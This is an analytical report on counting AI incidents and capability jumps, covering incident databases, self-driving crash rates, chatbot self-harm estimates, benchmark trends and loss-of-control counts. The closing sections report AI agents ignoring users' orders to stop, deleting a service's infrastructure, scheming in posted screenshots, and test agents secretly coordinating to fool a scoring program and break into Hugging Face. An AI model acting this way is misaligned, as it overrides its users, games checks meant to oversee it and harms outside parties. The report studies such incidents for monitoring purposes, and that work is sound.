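Volunteers submit reports of alleged harm or near harm, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide which ones qualify. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, count 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named people. Most of these people submit articles they happen to come across, so the count depends partly on what a small group reads. Editors also keep adding incidents from past years, and Our World in Data warns in *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) that the yearly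 figures may change.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a much larger and mostly automated monitor. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says the monitor uses a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, in which an AI system led to harm; hazards, in which one plausibly could; and unrelated events. Stanford HAI reports a monthly peak of 435 incidents, in January 2026.

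By November 10, 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* contained about 18,935 incidents and hazards. Entries from that week include an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government website, Claude's deletion of a law professor's lecture notes (he got them back), and a forecast that AI may eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years. A count of entries this different does not measure total harm.

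The monitor can also count one event several times, because articles published more than four days after the event often become separate entries. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of self-harm involving chatbots in 2025 and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

### Three quantities in one count

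Any count of this kind is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm recorded

The AI Incident Database's count rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025, but that alone doesn't show whether harm per use rose or fell. If AI use doubled and the share of incidents recorded stayed the same, harm per use fell by 22%. If use doubled but the share recorded halved, harm per use rose by 55%.

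The share of incidents that gets recorded is probably the hardest of the three to estimate. Publicity can raise it, as it does for vaccine side effects. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, describes how it can also fall as AI becomes routine and individual failures get less coverage. The study suggests that this second effect is much stronger, but nobody has measured either one well enough to correct for it.

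Coverage also varies between companies and kinds of harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that databases built on news reports over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. Mengesha and colleagues contrast an American chatbot's shocking reply, which goes viral, with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a country where few speak English. The credit-scoring model may do more harm, but individual victims may lack the means to pursue the matter and journalists may never hear of it.

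*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of failures by AI agents, adds that good disclosure programmes make companies more visible in such records, while safeguards that worked seldom appear. A single record can cover one victim or an entire malware campaign. The paper therefore warns against treating any of its counts as an estimate of how often agents fail.

### Incidents as a share of AI news

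The OECD has tried to correct for the growth in news coverage. At a conference in January 2026, OECD (2026) reported that incidents were rising in number but stable as a share of all AI-related events in the news. On the page for its incident monitor, which has entries up to November, the OECD instead says that the share has fallen. In either case, the rising count is not evidence that harm is growing faster than AI news in general.

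The share of AI news stories that report incidents is useful as a check on media attention, but it is not a rate of harm per use. If journalists wrote twice as many stories about AI investments and product launches while use and harm stayed the same, the share would fall by nearly half. The same problem affects comparisons between types of harm. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* divides the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, which can fall just because another theme has become more newsworthy.

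### Self-driving cars in California

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, propose treating incident counts the way epidemiologists treat incomplete reports of a disease. They correct the counts for reporting delays, exposure and media attention, and place each type of incident in one of six phases: no evidence of occurrence, rare, rapidly expanding, endemic without effective safeguards, endemic with effective safeguards, and rare because safeguards work.

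California's official record of self-driving car collisions made it possible to test whether news reports are a good guide to the number of crashes. Companies that test such cars there have to report every collision within ten days, and their mileage every year. If news reports were a good guide, the number of crashes in the AI Incident Database, which relies on them, should have risen and fallen with the official count.

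The database's monthly count of self-driving incidents barely tracked the number of collision reports California received. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database never had more than four such incidents in a month, while California received up to 22 reports. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, so one accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Allowing for a two-month delay in news coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

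Abraham and colleagues also assigned phases from each series separately. The phases matched in 15% of months, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.062. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, although companies kept reporting collisions to the state. Applying the rule of three to those months would have given an upper limit only for the rate of newsworthy crashes.

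Some of the mismatch was unavoidable, because a series with zero to four incidents a month is mostly noise and the database includes incidents outside California. But publicity can also make the two records move in opposite directions. In October 2023 the company Cruise suspended its service after one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged them about 20 feet. Cruise's reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, while incidents in the database rose slightly over the following months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to the news coverage.

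Companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California between December 2020 and November 2024, and the database recorded 39 incidents in that period, or 1.67 per million miles. Chance variation alone gives a range of roughly 1.2 to 2.3. The incident count is also too broad, because it isn't limited to California as the mileage is.

The rate fell over those four years, but the fall was not statistically significant. If the rate had been constant, chance would have produced a trend at least that strong about a quarter of the time (p = 0.274). Abraham and colleagues suggest that more driving, rather than more danger per mile, accounts for the incidents. That may be right, but 39 incidents are too few to establish it.

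They argue that experts can still learn from the database by reading the reports instead of counting them. To test this, they left out Tesla's cars, which had human supervisors, and identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. Two of these matched important changes in the official record. The test was not blind, since they had already analysed that record. They also acknowledge that the turning points are changes in how much companies drove, not in how dangerous the cars were.

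### Deepfakes and GitHub stars

No agency counts deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings and videos made with AI. Abraham and colleagues therefore used GitHub stars to measure exposure for the 296 deepfake incidents in the database between March 2017 and September 2025. GitHub is a website where programmers share code and can star projects they like. The researchers added up the stars of eight deepfake programs, halving each star's weight every two years, and measured publicity by Google searches for "deepfake".

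Abraham and colleagues then predicted the number of incidents each month from these measures and a time trend, and looked for lasting changes in the gap between the actual and predicted numbers. The gap rose in March 2022 and stayed higher until the data ended. They conclude that deepfake incidents had become endemic.

Deepfake incidents certainly became more common in the database, but the date of the shift is less certain. Under other reasonable settings, it falls in September 2021, February 2022 or January 2023. With the January 2023 date, the database had 0.7 incidents a month from October 2021 to December 2022 and 6.7 a month over the next two years, so most of the increase came well after March 2022. Because the date is so uncertain, a program released around March 2022 is a weak candidate for the cause.

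GitHub stars are also a poor substitute for the number of deepfakes. One person can star a program and never use it, while another makes thousands of videos on a commercial website that has no stars. From February to September 2025, the database had 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in any period, but the adjusted risk was close to its long-run average because the number of stars had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had really fallen or the stars had only grown faster than the incidents. Their three forecasting models predict 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month for the following year.

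### Asking a question that has a rate for an answer

Mengesha and colleagues start from a narrower question, which requires an analyst to specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. It takes the form "Among [subjects] that [have some exposure], how many [harmful events] per [period]?" This resembles an epidemiologist's case definition, but it also specifies the exposure.

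The analyst estimates both harm and exposure for two periods, using the best method that the evidence allows:

1. Read the number from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports.
2. Combine several partial sources into an estimate.
3. Ask experts for a plausible range.
4. Abstain, if the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree.

The weaker of the two estimates determines how much confidence to place in the result. Dividing harm by exposure then gives harm per use, and the two trends together give one of four trajectories:

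| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per use rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per use falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

The analyst gives each estimate a margin of error, and a simulation uses these ranges to calculate the probability of each trajectory. Simulated results with a nearly flat trend count as "unclassifiable".

Comparing two periods has an advantage over estimating a rate for one, because the trend will be right even if a database records only 1% of cases in both years. As in vaccine monitoring, this works only if the share recorded is stable, which is doubtful for AI because publicity about it changes so quickly.

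Deciding which incidents match a question takes some judgement, even when the question is precise. When several people did this independently, their agreement (average kappa) was 0.68 for a question about chatbots and 0.56 for one about injuries from self-driving cars.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The paper's main example is how often chatbots encourage thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage them, when American users seek support for such thoughts. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations these entries described rose from two to at least 10,014, almost entirely because two of the 2025 entries covered large numbers of users or chatbots instead of individual cases.

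Mengesha and colleagues therefore built an estimate from other sources. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to estimated user numbers for all the main chatbots, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They also used OpenAI's published test results for its models to estimate that about 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

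Multiplying the number of conversations by these percentages gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harmful conversations rose by a factor of 1.7 while exposure tripled, so the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%. In the simulation, "mitigating" had a probability of 59%, "unclassifiable" 32% and "escalating" 10%.

The example shows how the number of harmful conversations can grow while the rate falls. But the fall comes entirely from OpenAI's tests. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the failure percentages, so dividing harm by exposure returns those same percentages. Nobody observed how often chatbots failed real users in 2024. The tests also used especially challenging conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones, and other companies' chatbots may not have improved at the same pace. A fall in the rate is plausible,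 but forecasters should not rely on 33% as a background rate.

### A stronger case and two abstentions

The same method gives a much firmer answer for self-driving cars. Federal rules require companies to report certain crashes anywhere in the United States, and Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025 that involved injury or property damage. They estimated that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 reports per million miles. The simulation gave "mitigating" a probability of 91%.

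The mileage for 2025 is the least reliable figure. It is scaled up from Waymo's published milestones, assuming that Waymo drives 49 to 68% of all autonomous miles. Using 68% instead of the midpoint would lower the 2025 mileage to about 137 million and raise the rate to 7.5. That is still below the 2024 rate, so the conclusion holds, although the size of the fall is uncertain.

Mengesha and colleagues gave no estimate for cyberattacks on large financial firms. One widely used industry report showed data breaches at large firms falling from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably reflects a change in which organisations contributed data. No source recorded which breaches involved AI, and attackers don't announce their failed attempts, so both the harm and the exposure were unknown.

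They also abstained on deepfake scams. Abraham and colleagues had been willing to classify deepfake incidents in general, though the two papers share three authors. Scams are only one use of deepfakes, so the questions differ, but abstaining is safer when the only available measure of exposure is as indirect as GitHub stars.

### What the law requires companies to report

Mengesha and colleagues summarise the reporting laws as they stood in May 2026:

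| Jurisdiction | Who has to report | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems, and providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents |
| California | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control |
| New York, from 2027 | A similarly small group | Similar events |

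In the EU, reports about high-risk systems go to national authorities, and reports about general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office. The definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious, and no rule requires these bodies to combine or publish the reports. The California and New York laws don't require public disclosure either. These laws may help regulators investigate individual cases, but they don't give outside forecasters a count of incidents.

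More reporting rules may follow. In November 2026, after the breach of the government website, Australia's prime minister announced a regulator that would require rapid incident reporting, according to the OECD monitor. In the United States, H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June, would define AI incidents and begin to set up federal reporting.

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, explains that companies seldom volunteer the information because a detailed record of harm is what a plaintiff's lawyer would want to obtain in a lawsuit. Many companies do keep user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". He recommends that governments start with security incidents, because they already have systems for sharing information about software vulnerabilities and companies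 object less.

### The missing exposure data

Better incident reports would improve the count of incidents, but calculating a rate also requires the amount of use. California's rules for self-driving cars are unusual because they require companies to report mileage as well as collisions. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) argues that data on the amount of use are missing in nearly every other field. It cites an estimate that 99% of the 500 largest American companies use software to track job applicants. But nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI affects, because neither employers nor software vendors have to disclose it.

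In healthcare, even the unit of exposure is unsettled. Santoro considers three candidates: every output an AI system produces, every recommendation a clinician responds to, and every patient visit in which AI plays any part. Suppose a patient is harmed in one visit in 1,000, and each visit involves two such recommendations and 200 outputs. The rate is 1 in 1,000 visits, 1 in 2,000 recommendations or 1 in 200,000 outputs. If added background outputs bring the total to 400 per visit, the rate per output halves although patients are no safer.

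Visits are the easiest of the three to estimate, but counting them gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as one that decided the treatment. Recommendations are closer to what a hospital wants to know. Hospitals could count them if electronic records marked which decisions involved AI, but most don't yet. Even then, a hospital couldn't tell from the rate alone whether AI caused the harm, and would need a comparison with similar patients whose doctors worked without it.

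Possible units for measuring the use of AI agents include hours, tasks and individual actions. The organisations that deploy agents are best placed to count all three. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends using those organisations' internal audit data and records of near misses (failures caught before they took effect). Aviation has a confidential system for reporting near misses, but most fields that use AI have nothing as well developed. A near-miss record would be especially useful for rare harms, because it would contain many more events than a list of accidents.

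### Which incidents have a background rate today

| Kind of incident | Evidence of harm | Evidence of exposure | Usable background rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes of self-driving cars in the United States | Mandatory reports | Miles driven, partly estimated | Yes |
| Harmful chatbot responses about self-harm | Estimate based on one company's tests | Estimate based on user numbers | Rough estimate only |
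| Deepfakes | News reports | GitHub stars | No |
| AI-enabled breaches at large financial firms | Breach reports that don't record AI's role | Number of attacks unknown | No |
| Discrimination by hiring software | Lawsuits and other documented cases | Number of decisions unknown | No |
| Harm to patients from medical AI | Hospital reports of adverse events | No agreed unit | No |
| Failures of AI agents | Public disclosures | Not public | No |

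The last row includes incidents in which agents disobey their users, which are the most relevant to a loss-of-control catastrophe. A forecaster can still use the databases to learn that a type of failure has happened, and sometimes to put a lower limit on how often, but not to estimate a rate per task or per hour of use.

Even the rate for self-driving cars goes out of date quickly. At the 2024 rate of 9.4 crash reports per million miles, the 187 million miles driven in 2025 would have produced about 1,760 reports. Companies filed 1,021, so a forecaster who knew the mileage in advance and assumed a constant rate would have predicted 72% too many.

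## Capability jumps measured against the trend

Rates of AI incidents go out of date partly because AI systems keep improving. This improvement has its own baseline, which comes from researchers' tests of each new model rather than from counting events. Test scores normally rise, so the baseline for the next model is a trend, much like the one Serfling used for influenza deaths. Individual results scatter around the trend because models differ and tests are noisy. The usual amount of scatter determines how far above the trend a result must be to be surprising.

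A capability jump is a large gap between a new result and the trend. To compare tests that use different scales, a forecaster can express the gap in months of normal progress:

months ahead = (new score − score the trend predicts for that date) / normal progress per month

If scores normally rise by one point a month, and a model scores 106 when the trend predicts 100, it is six months ahead.

A single high score could also be the start of a lasting increase in the pace of progress. Suppose normal progress is 12 points a year. After a one-off jump of 6 points, later models stay 6 points above the old trend. If the pace doubles instead, they are 12 points above it after one year and 24 after two. If the score overstated the model's capability, later models return to the old trend. A chart that shows only record scores won't show that return at first, because a record never falls. It usually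 takes several more results to tell these possibilities apart.

### How often technologies have jumped

The research group AI Impacts looked for jumps in the history of technology in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). Researchers gathered candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions, then looked for historical data on each. They compared every new data point with an extrapolation from the previous one. For example, if a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, a result of 800 represents 100 years of progress in 5 years, a jump of 95 years.

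A jump counted as large if it equaled at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and as robust if it clearly departed from a well-established trend. Of 38 trends, 12 had at least one large, robust jump, and ten events produced all of these jumps. On average, each trend had about one such jump every 1,000 years, which implies a 1% chance of one in any given trend over ten years.

AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The number of jumps also depends on how they assumed each trend would have continued. For example, the size of Royal Navy warships had 17 jumps of 10 to 100 years across two measures with the usual straight-line or exponential extrapolation, but none with a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than an exponential. AI Impacts adds that the data probably contain many minor errors.

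Two of the trends were in AI. The best chess programs made no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition made no such jump either when AlexNet, a neural network that helped start the current era of AI, entered a contest in 2012, though AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results for comparison. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing argument for expecting large jumps in AI more often than this very low base rate, but leaves the question open.

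### Was Claude Fable 5.2 a jump?

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI ability, into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the gain was equal to a little over four months of progress at the usual rate.

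Whether that is surprising depends on how much time passed between the two models. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) came out on September 3, when OpenAI was launching the model, and Voss (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*, dates Fable 5.2 to November 9. In those 67 days, normal progress would have been 2.6 points, so the new record came about two months early. The gap is larger when measured from Epoch AI's trend line, because GPT-6 Astra was already above it:

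| Model | Score | Trend on that date | 90% range for a new record | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 165.3 | 162.0 to 170.8 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 167.9 | 164.4 to 173.9 | 5 |

Fable 5.2 is at the top of its range. If the trend had continued unchanged, a new record would be that high only about 5% of the time. None of the 13 records Epoch AI used to calculate the trend was more than 1.7 points above it.

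However, a model's score can change. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave that model a score of 166, three points lower than Epoch AI reported in November. The trend line uses scores from September 1. If Fable 5.2's score is also about three points higher than it would have been on the earlier scale, its comparable score is 171, less than three months ahead of the trend and well within the range. Fable 5.2 was probably ahead of the trend, but the evidence is too weak to call it a jump.

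It was not a jump by AI Impacts' standard. Ten years of progress on this index would be 140 points, and only about 120 points separate Fable 5.2 from the weakest model on Epoch AI's list. The low base rate for jumps of a century or more therefore does little to help estimate how often AI will jump ahead by six months or a year.

### The choice of scale

The Remote Labor Index seems to show a much bigger jump. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. In its November 2026 announcement of Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported 41.3% for the new model and about 21% each for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

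Suppose a forecaster takes 2.5% in October 2025 and 21% in early September 2026 as the trend. The rise from 21% to 41.3% then represents very different amounts of progress on different scales:

| Scale | Normal progress per month | Progress from 21% to 41.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 1.85 points | 11 months |
| Percentage growth in the score | 24% | 3 months |
| Growth in the odds of success | 26% | 4 months |

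About two months passed between the two models, so Fable 5.2 was nine months, one month or two months ahead of the trend, depending on the scale. The first two scales eventually predict scores above 100%, so the third is the easiest to defend. But two data points are not enough to confirm any trend or to measure the scatter around it. Neither of the other models is Fable 5.2's direct predecessor, so 21% may not have been the previous record.

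Percentage scores can make steady progress look like a jump. For its index of mathematics benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a model in which the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ (theta) is the AI model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Let a be 1, and let ability rise in equal steps from 4 units below the difficulty to 4 units above it. The score goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Progress seems slow, then sudden, then slow again, although ability rose by the same amount each time.

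Scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, rose in a similar way. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's models went from under 10% to 88% within months. GPT-6 Astra later reached 98%, which leaves almost no room for another jump.

A model can also jump ahead of the trend on one test but not on another. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 65.5% on the software benchmark APEX-SWE, 20 points above the previous best. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) calls this the largest jump between consecutive leading models the company had recorded on the test. But Fable 5 raised the record on Epoch AI's index by only 0.8 points, or about three weeks of progress, though nearly seven weeks had passed since the previous record. AI Impacts found a similar contrast with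 nuclear weapons, which were a jump of about 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per unit of weight but did not clearly improve cost-effectiveness.

Developers test each model on many benchmarks, so some scores will jump by chance, just as vaccine monitors who check dozens of side effects get some false alarms. A forecaster should therefore choose the benchmark before seeing the results.

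Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size. Tests can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. Converting the gap into months doesn't fully solve this. To convert a score above the previous record, the forecaster has to extrapolate the trend, and the result depends on the scale used, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another.

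### Tests for a change of slope

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so a good fit is weak evidence that progress has accelerated. In its April 2026 report on acceleration, Epoch AI instead tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted data they had not been fitted to. The researchers fitted each curve to the early results, measured its errors mainly over the next six months, then added another result and repeated the process.

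On three of four measures, including the index, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. Reasoning models started with a jump above the earlier trend and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts at writing code, with no outside tools, and has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use them for training, so other abilities may not have accelerated as much.

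On the index, the trend line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the older line, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the earlier pace of 6 points a year. If the older line had continued to November 2026, it would have reached about 146, compared with 168 on the new one. The initial jump accounts for less than 5 points of that gap, and the steeper slope accounts for about 17.

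The change would have been hard to recognise when it began. The first record by a reasoning model, o1-mini in September 2024, was within the 90% range that Epoch AI calculates for the older trend. OpenAI's o1, released three months later, was clearly above it. The date of the change is also uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024 on the index, before there were any reasoning models, and to October 2024 on another measure.

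### Time horizons and changes in the task set

That other measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR records how long human experts take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a curve to an AI agent's results to estimate the agent's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster than a human expert, because the horizon measures the difficulty of the task.

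From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Over two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 11 hours at the old pace and about 100 at the new one.

METR has changed its tasks over time because the best models were completing nearly all of them. When few tasks are too hard for a model, its horizon depends on only a handful of results. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or about 13 months of progress at the current pace, so a jump equal to six months of progress could easily go unnoticed.

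A new set of tasks can make measurements precise again, but it can also distort the trend. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a new set without retesting the models from before 2023, so the long-run trend had to combine old scores with new ones. The long-run doubling time remained 196 days, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that METR's estimate of the recent rate of progress became much higher. If models do better on the new tasks than on the old ones, a combined trend steepens even when no model has improved. The safest remedy is to test some older models on both sets.

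The task set changed again for the November estimate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and gives the earlier doubling time as four months. The difference between 4 and 3.6 months is small enough that the new tasks could explain it, but the drop from 7 months to 3.6 is much harder to explain that way.

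*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports this with a reanalysis of METR's data that allows for uncertainty in how long people take to finish each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the trend up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

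### Progress that the trend misses

Public trends use release dates, and developers often have stronger models than those they have released. If a company keeps a model private for six months and its rivals don't advance, the public record shows no progress and then a jump, even if the company's own progress was steady. A real jump inside the company would be invisible until release. Outside evaluators can look earlier, but the public may not see their evidence. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them.

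Benchmarks also hide progress once models score near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 99.9% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, so a far more capable model could hardly score higher. The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how the test is run. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that the same model scored 62.7% with the standard testing software. Comparing the 99.9% with an earlier model's score on the standard software would show a jump that came partly from the different setup.

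An ability that nobody has tested has no measured trend. The first test gives a level, and researchers need several more to learn how fast the ability normally improves. METR recently asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. If a model produces a good one next year, that result alone won't show whether the improvement was sudden or had been building for months. Broad indexes don't solve this problem, because a large gain in one dangerous skill may barely move an average over many benchmarks.

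### From a jump to a catastrophe

AI Impacts studied jumps because advanced AI that arrives through one is arguably more likely to be surprising, disruptive and dangerous, and to shift power. But a jump in a test score does no harm by itself, and models with high scores don't always do well at real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index.

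AI could also reach a threshold where catastrophe becomes possible through steady progress, without a jump. Suppose some kind of attack becomes possible at 182 on the index. At 14 points a year, AI would get there from 168 in one year. A lasting jump of 5 points would shorten this to about eight months, and doubling the slope would shorten it to six. The trend can therefore help a forecaster estimate how much time is left to prepare. The chance that AI systems would carry out such an attack, or that people would fail to stop them, depends on how the systems behave and how well the safeguards work, which capability scores don't measure.

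## Recorded cases of AI systems acting outside their users' control

Several organisations have begun to record loss-of-control incidents, which are limited cases in which an AI system acts against the instructions or restrictions set for it. In one incident, an agent with access to a user's inbox deleted or archived hundreds of emails while the user repeatedly told it to stop. No recorded incident amounts to a loss-of-control catastrophe.

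### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

AI users often post screenshots when a system does something alarming. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched such posts on the social network X for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers did not intend. They also counted related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, and narrowed the posts down in four steps:

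1. They collected 3,391,950 posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. Each mentioned AI, contained a term linked to scheming or an expression of shock, and included an image or a link to a chat.
2. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly about something else, with instructions to keep doubtful ones. This left 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each remaining post out of 9. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot that was easier to explain as scheming or related behaviour than as an ordinary error. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
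4. The researchers merged posts about the same event and removed cases from experiments, which left 698 incidents.

On 52 test posts, the model's scores agreed with the consensus of two expert reviewers (kappa 0.77) about as closely as the reviewers agreed with each other (0.70). However, consistent scoring does not rule out convincing fakes, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that some of the reports may not be authentic.

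The method can also mistakenly merge posts about separate incidents if the posts are similarly worded and describe the same product doing the same kind of thing within 60 days. Such mistakes become more likely as incidents become more common, so the method may understate growth.

Most of the incidents did little harm, or harm that users could undo. In one of the worst, a coding agent deleted a service's entire infrastructure, including a database with two and a half years of student work.

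### Why posts are not a measure of use

Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because if the incidents were independent, the 95% range for the increase would be about 3.8-fold to 6.4-fold.

People might have been posting more, so the researchers compared the rise in incidents with two other series. Posts that passed the first filter grew by a factor of 1.7, from 31,159 to 53,449. Posts that mentioned AI and expressed a negative reaction grew by a factor of 1.3, from 151,683 to 192,479. General growth in complaints about AI therefore explains only a small part of the rise in incidents.

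Neither series measures how much people used AI agents. Someone who switches from asking a chatbot a few questions a day to running a coding agent overnight gives AI far more opportunities to disobey, but may not complain about AI any more often. If users posted the same share of incidents throughout, the number of incidents per hour of use stayed the same if agent use also grew 4.9-fold, rose about 2.5-fold if use doubled, and about halved if use grew tenfold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that greater use or more attention to well-documented cases could explain the increase.

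### The count after March

The centre has continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the number in June. 0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* gives the July figure as 306, an increase of 93.67%, which puts June at 158. It also gives a total of 1,664 incidents by August. If that total includes the original 698, at most 502 are left for the period from mid-March to the end of May:

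| Period | Incidents | Incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
| October 12 to November 12, 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| November 13 to February 8 | 314 | 3.6 |
| February 9 to March 12, 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| March 13 to May 31 | At most 502 | At most 6.3 |
| June | 158 | 5.3 |
| July | 306 | 9.9 |

July may have had the most incidents of any calendar month so far, because the 319 incidents in February and March were spread over parts of both months. But the daily rate had fallen by almost half since late winter, and in July it only returned to its earlier level. If the number of incidents had kept growing nearly fivefold every four months, July would have had about 2,000.

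Publicity may have contributed to the July figure. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems. If the observatory's count grew at June's pace until then, it must have grown by about 18 a day for the rest of the month. Daily figures would show whether the pace increased after the disclosure.

Incident counts depend heavily on the counting method. The OECD's news-based monitor covers the observatory's July announcement in one entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), so more than 300 incidents in the observatory's record count as one in the OECD's.

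### The break-ins of summer 2026

The incident that OpenAI disclosed on July 21 began on July 8, when the company started a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Many had impossible tasks, so they worked together on ways to fool the scoring program. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

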